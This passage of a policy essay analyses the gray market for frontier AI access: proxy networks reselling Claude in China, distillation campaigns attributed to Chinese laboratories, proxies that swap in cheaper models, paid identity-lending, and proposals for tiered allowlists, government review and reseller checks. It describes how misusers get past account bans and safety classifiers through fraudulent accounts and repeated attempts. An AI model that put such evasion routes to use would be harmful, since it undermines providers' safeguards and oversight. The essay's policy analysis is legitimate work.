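Measurements of the network are consistent with a large market. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 of these servers from eight days of scanning data, and that the count later passed 80,000. In one group of 304 servers in the United States, the company's researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per server. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

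None of these figures is a count of customers. An internet address can belong to one programmer or a whole office, and not every proxy server belongs to a business, since some developers run one for themselves.

The figures also don't show what the customers were doing. Seventeen of the servers sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't see the requests, so it couldn't confirm distillation. Ordinary programming might produce the same imbalance, because a coding assistant often sends long files and the earlier conversation with each request and gets back a few lines. A laboratory collecting training data would presumably want longer answers.

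Qian's evidence is stronger on the trade itself than on its customers. The sellers advertise in public, so outsiders can check that the trade exists and what the sellers charge. Her account of who the customers are rests largely on informal conversations and desk research, and she gives no count. It seems plausible to me that ordinary developers far outnumber laboratories, because there are so few laboratories, but each group's share of requests could be quite different from its share of customers.

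Qian says she couldn't establish two things. The first is how many of the accounts behind the proxies come from stolen or fraudulent payment cards, which she calls "difficult to verify". The second is whether the operators systematically keep and sell their customers' requests and the model's answers. Chinese developers say this happens, and some say the profit comes from it. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate online, but Qian calls the claim of systematic sale unverified. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of her work, warns that parts of it haven't been independently checked, but states the sale of logs as fact.

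### The distillation networks

In its February 2026 account of three Chinese laboratories, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed only about 150,000, less than 1%, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

The number of exchanges per account also varied widely around the average of under 700. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, ten times the overall average, and would have stood out more.

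One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This supports part of Qian's argument, because it means at least one laboratory was using a network that also served other people. The mixing also makes the accounts harder to judge, because a provider that looks at one of them may see a student's homework, a programmer's bug and a laboratory's distillation request in the same hour.

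The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba was larger. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* draws on a copy of a letter to US senators and White House officials, in which Anthropic claimed that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Standard gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June 2026. Over those 45 days, the exchanges averaged 640,000 a day but only about 26 a day per account, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning.

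Alibaba declined to comment to Bloomberg and didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic also complained that Alibaba had continued the campaign after a White House memo warned foreign companies about distillation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. The memo is dated 23 April, a day after the campaign began. China's embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

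Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges on its own service are more credible than its claims about which company was behind them. Linking accounts to a particular company is harder, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic did it. Anthropic says that it matched technical records, and that in some of the February cases other companies had seen the same actors. It also had something to gain, since it used the Alibaba letter to ask Congress for tighter chip export controls and penalties on companies that distil. Critics of the February claims had already accused it of wanting regulation that would hurt its Chinese competitors.

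The accusation against Alibaba has some outside support, because OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users over suspected distillation the same month. MeriTalk reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including all four that Anthropic had accused, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own data, which would make their statement weaker support for Anthropic's accusations.

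If Anthropic's attributions are right, all four companies had more than 44 million exchanges with Claude in total, even though its denylist already barred them by country and ownership. Anthropic detected them through monitoring, in MiniMax's case while the campaign was still running. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

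### What proxy customers receive

People who buy from a proxy may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, audited proxy services in two stages.

The team started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. The code for 92 of them called a language model through an API, and 21 of those 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, which brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services, and four services had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

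For the second stage, they tested three of the 17 services, picked for popularity, accessibility and choice of models. Between September and December 2025, they put the same questions to eight models through each service and through the official API. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official API and about 37% through the three services.

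Qian cites this result as evidence that proxies swap models and writes that the team audited all 17, but the audit doesn't quite support either statement. A fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions, matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money, though they couldn't confirm this.

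The evidence of swapping is stronger for other models. Of the 24 combinations of model and service, 11 failed the fingerprint test. On two services, the supposed GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged GPT-5's full official price. When the team tried the test on models it had set up itself, the test wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones. At that rate, 24 genuine combinations would produce less than one false alarm on average.

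In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. The price did not indicate the quality of the model.

A misuser who pays a proxy for a frontier model and gets a small one can do less damage, so counting the people who get in through proxies may overstate the harm. But some of the combinations did closely match the official service, so it would be unwise to rely on this. Legitimate users are also harmed, because a student who studies medicine with the degraded Gemini gets mostly wrong answers and may blame Google. Under one kind of attack, Gemini's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google but about 0.67 through the proxies, so a safety researcher who tested it through a proxy would report a safer model than the one Google sells.

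### Borrowed names and stolen accounts

In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng found people who had opened and verified accounts for strangers for very little money, although identity checks were supposed to make new accounts expensive. One 24-year-old woman earned about $1, which she said was 3% of her monthly income. A student who recruited about 20 others didn't know who would end up with the accounts. In November 2026, an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks.

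These recruits lent their identity for a dollar, although Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to do so. The buyer pays more than the recruit receives, but the amount is still small. One online shop charged $20 for verification on top of a $180 monthly subscription, adding about 11% to the first month's bill.

A stolen account belongs to a real customer who passed every check, so neither list gives the provider a reason to refuse the login. If the provider later notices misuse and bans the account, the ban applies to the owner. Team Cymru thinks some sellers may get accounts through theft, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

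People who lend their names may be harmed later. Qian points out that whoever holds a copy of someone's face and documents can reuse them to open fraudulent financial accounts, and the person in the documents would face the consequences. The rule of comparison omits this harm because these people are neither excluded users nor misusers. A provider that demands identity documents from everyone helps create the market for those documents.

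### Bans and replacement accounts

Qian argues that bans on single accounts leave the market intact. Few people in the trade run the whole operation. Some supply accounts, others run the proxies, and others sell to the public. If a provider bans a proxy's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours. A US House committee similarly found in April 2026 that Chinese users and companies kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after American laboratories tightened their controls, according to ASIS International.

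The sellers stayed in business, but the bans evidently wasted some customers' time and money and could lead some to give up. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image company in China, told Cheng he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts to bans. For a while he bought another each time. After Google released a new Gemini model in November, he added three Gemini accounts and said he might spend the money on Gemini instead if he lost another Claude account. Macheng Shen, an independent researcher, had two accounts banned and paid about $190 for a third that he never managed to use.

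Liu's case also shows why the effect of a ban is hard to judge from one provider's records. Anthropic would see that a banned user had stopped coming back and could count the ban as a success. But if the ban was meant to keep American models from Chinese companies, it failed, because Liu was using Google's instead.

An allowlist with approval could do more than bans because it would make accounts scarce. A network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 approvals, and Project Glasswing had only about 200 members in June. Registration alone wouldn't make accounts scarce, since the recruits in Indonesia are real people with real documents.

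A proxy operator who wanted access to a model that requires approval would probably look for one approved organisation with careless managers and put many customers behind its account. That concentrates the risk, but it also changes the account's traffic in ways the provider could notice. If a hospital with 300 staff starts sending requests around the clock on subjects unrelated to medicine, this should stand out to anyone who reads the traffic. When the model is offered through a cloud platform, the platform may have to do this monitoring instead of the provider.

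## Combining the lists and deciding who keeps them

Requiring approval can make accounts scarce, but no provider could review hundreds of millions of people before letting them use a chatbot. Providers can instead match the check to what each customer wants to do.

| Use | Who gets in | What the provider asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, such as chat and modest API traffic | Anyone not on the denylist | An email address and perhaps a payment card |
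| Heavy use, such as automated requests in bulk | Anyone who proves who they are | An identity document or company papers |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as writing exploits | Anyone a reviewer approves | Evidence of the purpose and of permission for the work |

Providers have already built parts of a mixed design, including Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. In the earlier invented example, the allowlist excluded a hundredth as many legitimate users per extra misuser stopped when only a small group wanted the model as when demand was broad. A mixed design therefore aims to use the allowlist only for dangerous capabilities, and to avoid shutting out the many legitimate users who want the rest.

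### One researcher through all three checks

Suppose a freelance researcher looks for security flaws in infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a hospital patient's vein. At first she uses the model to explain published security notices and tidy up her reports. To sign up, she gives an email address and a payment card. The provider finds neither on its denylist, so she starts work within a minute.

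Then she writes a program that sends the model all of a pump's software overnight, file by file. This exceeds the limit for ordinary use, so the provider asks for a passport and a selfie. It doesn't ask what the work is for. If she refuses, she can continue slowly under the ordinary limit.

The model finds what looks like a flaw, but the manufacturer won't recall thousands of pumps without proof that an attacker could use it. She needs a working exploit, which the public model won't write. She applies for approval with a letter from the manufacturer, and a reviewer rings the manufacturer on a number from its website rather than the one in the letter. The approval covers this pump and this model for 60 days. If the reviewer had turned her down, she would have gone without the exploit but kept the rest of her access.

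Of these steps, only the reviewer's phone call would give a criminal with a real passport much trouble. But each call takes a person's time, so the provider can't make one about everyone.

### Separating the dangerous capability from the rest

The design works only if the provider can withhold the ability to write exploits and leave the rest of the model useful. It can train a separate specialist model or put filters on the public version. With filters, the public model can still write exploits, so anyone who gets around them can use that ability without being on the approved list.

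Anthropic's new classifier for Fable blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If a misuser had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The attempts probably aren't independent, and a provider should suspend an account long before its hundredth blocked request. But ordinary use is open to strangers, so a suspended misuser can come back with a new account. A weak denylist therefore makes the filters less effective, because it gives the misuser more attempts to get past them.

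Some harmful capabilities can barely be separated from useful ones. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help people fix or exploit them, and general programming skill helps with both. Biology is probably easier to separate, since few accountants or programmers need help with virology.

The line between ordinary and heavy use has a similar weakness. If registration started at 100 requests a day, a typical account in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with about 26 exchanges a day, would never have had to register. To avoid registering under a limit of 10 a day, the operators would have needed more than twice as many accounts, but that limit would also have required many ordinary programmers to verify their identity. A provider that wants registration to hinder distillation has to work out which accounts are linked and count their traffic together.

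### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Since June the US government has had an official but voluntary role in deciding who gets approval. Under the executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model, or give anyone a right they could enforce against the government in court.

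The 30 days were a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials also had to design a framework setting out how all this would work. They had finished it by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

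The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. The order has no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) adds that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. However, taking part didn't protect Anthropic. According to HSF Kramer, the company had shown the government its model before release, and the Commerce Department still gave it 90 minutes to comply with the June ban.

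### Company, government or professional body

Besides the provider and the government, an accredited outside body could keep the list, just as professional bodies decide who may practise medicine or law. No such body appears to do this for AI customers yet, so its column in the table is a guess.

| | Company | Government | Professional body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | In outline | Classified threshold, unpublished framework | Likely, if accreditation requires it |
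| Speed | Can decide in days | Barred two models in hours, took weeks to relent | Slow to set up, quick for existing members |
| Notice and appeal | Mostly at its own discretion | Depends on the legal power it uses | Could hold hearings |
| Liability for a bad decision | Unsettled | Hard to establish | Unsettled |
| Whom it may favour | Large customers and partners | Domestic and well-connected firms | Established members |

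A company knows its own model best and can often watch what an approved customer does with it. It also earns money from the people it approves, so without some liability it has a reason to be lax. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. A federal task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

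Liability would push providers towards the opposite error, refusing legitimate users. The victim of an attack could sue the provider for approving the attacker, but a wrongly refused researcher would seldom have a claim worth bringing. A provider that is liable only for wrongful approvals will turn away borderline applicants, including many small security firms.

A government may know things about an applicant that no company can find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. Keeping the general rules secret is much harder to defend than keeping that information secret. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, points out that the NSA's criteria won't go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard. It also thinks the choice of trusted partners could give some companies a significant competitive advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*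 (Stan, 2026) says the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. Anyone harmed by someone on a government list who misused a model would probably struggle to win damages from the government, because US law protects many of officials' discretionary decisions.

The closest proposal to having an outside body keep the lists is a provision of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July. It would have independent verification organisations review the companies that train frontier models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Both the verification organisations and the auditors would check the AI companies rather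 than their customers.

A professional body for security researchers could examine a freelancer once, and every provider could accept the result. That would save her several applications, but any mistake would then apply at every provider. Suppose each of three providers wrongly approves 5% of misusers and wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants, independently of the others. A misuser who applies to all three has a 14% chance of getting in somewhere, while an honest researcher has only a 0.1% chance of being refused by all three. If one shared body with the same error rates made the decision, the misuser's chance would fall to 5%, but the researcher's chance of being refused everywhere would rise to 10%. The real difference would be smaller, because a weak application tends to fail everywhere. Still, a body with that much power over people's work would need a good appeals process from the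 start.

It may be better to divide the work. A professional body could publish the criteria and hear appeals, the provider could decide applications and monitor the accounts, and the government could name particular parties it has evidence against. Each might blame the others for a bad decision, so the rules would have to specify in advance who is responsible for what.

### Ownership checks down the reseller chain

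A list covers only the customers that somebody has checked, no matter who keeps it. The Atlantic Council wants policymakers to regulate the whole market of subsidiaries, resellers and investors instead of pursuing one firm at a time. It would extend "Know Your Vendor" checks and beneficial ownership disclosure to the full chain of AI resellers and business customers.

For the insurance clerk's assistant, AWS would presumably check who owns the software firm, and the software firm would check who owns the insurer. Such checks could catch the Chinese subsidiaries that bought Claude from a cloud platform, but not the operator of an unauthorised proxy, who is already breaking the rules. They would also require every small software firm to investigate its clients. A law could limit the burden by covering only heavy use and approved capabilities, and by having each seller send its own supplier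 a yes or no instead of the ownership papers.

House bill 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is aimed at the dishonest intermediaries. As introduced in April, it would give the State Department 180 days to identify two kinds of foreign offender: those that extract the capabilities of American models, and "fraudulent account network providers", which knowingly supply accounts that get around a provider's location limits. The department would publish the names of those behind extraction attacks for up to five years. A committee of agencies would vote on whether the Entity List should include later offenders of either kind and any companies they own by half or more. The president could also freeze the property of both kinds of offender. A service would not count as a fraudulent network just because it helps people in restricted countries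 reach the internet for free expression.

The definition of extraction is broad enough to cover anyone who trains a model on another model's answers in breach of terms that forbid it, even without fraud. Read literally, it could put a French student who did this for a class project on the same public list as a state-backed laboratory. Critics cited in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) want Congress to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, along with a public summary of the evidence for each name. The summary matters because much of the evidence would come from the AI companies, and the State Department couldn't publish their confidential information without permission. The bill as introduced also had no procedure for contesting an entry.

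The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would need $35 million in spending through 2031. At the end of July, the committee vote was still the latest step the press had reported.

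A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October. It would have NIST and industry agree on a definition of a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing such attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for establishing them. An agreed definition could still be useful if it excluded the French student. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

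The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies check their customers, but its latest measure works through chip licences. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the rule requires a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. Data centres will therefore have to find out where their largest customers are based. But the rule is about computing power, and a company that sends questions to Claude isn't renting the chips Claude runs on.

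### The case against broad checks

The Cato Institute argues that mandatory customer checks for AI would repeat the failures of bank reporting. It breaks the case for the checks into eight premises and accepts little beyond the first.

1. **People are generally free to trade and keep what records they like.** Cato agrees.
2. **Some transactions carry more risk of crime.** Because the line between risky and routine cyber work is unclear, Cato expects providers that face penalties for missing a risky customer to flag every borderline case.
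3. **Nothing else would deal with the risk.** Governments haven't properly tested higher penalties, better-funded enforcement or support for better security.
4. **Reducing the risk takes detailed information about customers.** In a single year, US bank reporting cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, the IRS.
5. **Monitoring can pick out the right people.** A hospital's tester and a ransomware gang may type the same prompt, and the gang will lie about who it is.
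6. **Nobody will collect too much or misuse it.** The logs could show an attacker which firms have unpatched weaknesses, and researchers who know about the logs may stop asking questions.
7. **Detection leads to enforcement.** A US subpoena carries little weight in many of the countries where offenders live.
8. **Enforcement serves the public.** Agencies short of staff may go after start-ups because the hard cases are abroad.

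The bank figures work out to about 100,000 reports and $215 million for each investigation. They leave out investigations by other agencies and any crime that the reports deterred, so they may make reporting look less effective than it is. Cato's objection about foreign offenders also applies to its own alternative of higher penalties, which don't deter someone whom no US court can reach. A provider can refuse that person access without going to court. Much of the argument about enforcement is therefore weaker against checks that let a provider close an account than against checks that end in a report to the government.

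The identical-prompts example can support either side. When the prompts are the same, the provider has to learn something about the people sending them, and a gang that can lie on a form will find it much harder to get a hospital to confirm the lie by phone. Cato is right that this check can't work for everyone.

Privacy is the hardest of these objections to answer with the mixed design. Only the small group of users who apply for approval face the most intrusive questions, but their files are the ones an attacker would most like to steal. A provider can reduce the danger by recording that a reviewer confirmed the manufacturer's permission without keeping any description of the flaw, and by deleting the rest of the file when the project ends.

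Cato makes an exception for early access to the newest systems, so it does not object in principle to requiring approval for the top capabilities. It would object much more to compulsory registration for heavy use, which would have the provider collect documents from a great many people who have done nothing suspicious.

### The time before open-weight models catch up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put hosted models' lead over open-weight ones at less than a year, which limits how long any list is useful. The lead may depend partly on the lists. According to the Atlantic Council, American companies point to distillation as a leading reason Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have caught up so fast. If they are right, better control of accounts would make the lead last longer, though open-weight developers also make progress on their own.

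How much that time helps depends on how fast defenders can fix flaws. Suppose approved defenders use a new model to find 1,000 serious flaws, and the software's owners fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. The table shows how many are still unfixed when attackers get an equivalent open-weight model. The last two columns assume that the government has the model to itself for 30 or 90 days before the defenders start. All the numbers are invented except those two periods, which come from the signed order and its earlier draft.

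| Open-weight model arrives after | Defenders start at once | Defenders start after 30 days | Defenders start after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 354 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 6 months | 125 | 177 | 354 |
| 12 months | 16 | 22 | 44 |

With a six-month lead, the draft's 90 days would have left nearly three times as many flaws open as starting immediately. The table is a little unfair to the government because it doesn't account for how the government could use its early access for defence. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws.

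The speed of repair matters even more. If the owners took a year to fix half the flaws, about 700 of the 1,000 would still be open after six months, even if they started immediately. Browsers update themselves within days, but a hospital may keep an infusion pump for a decade. For equipment like that, a six-month delay helps little unless somebody also pays for the repairs.

A provider should therefore set a date for reviewing its approved list, and review it earlier if an open-weight model reaches the same capability before then. Once such a model is available, a misuser gains little by getting past the reviewer, but the approval process may still delay honest researchers.
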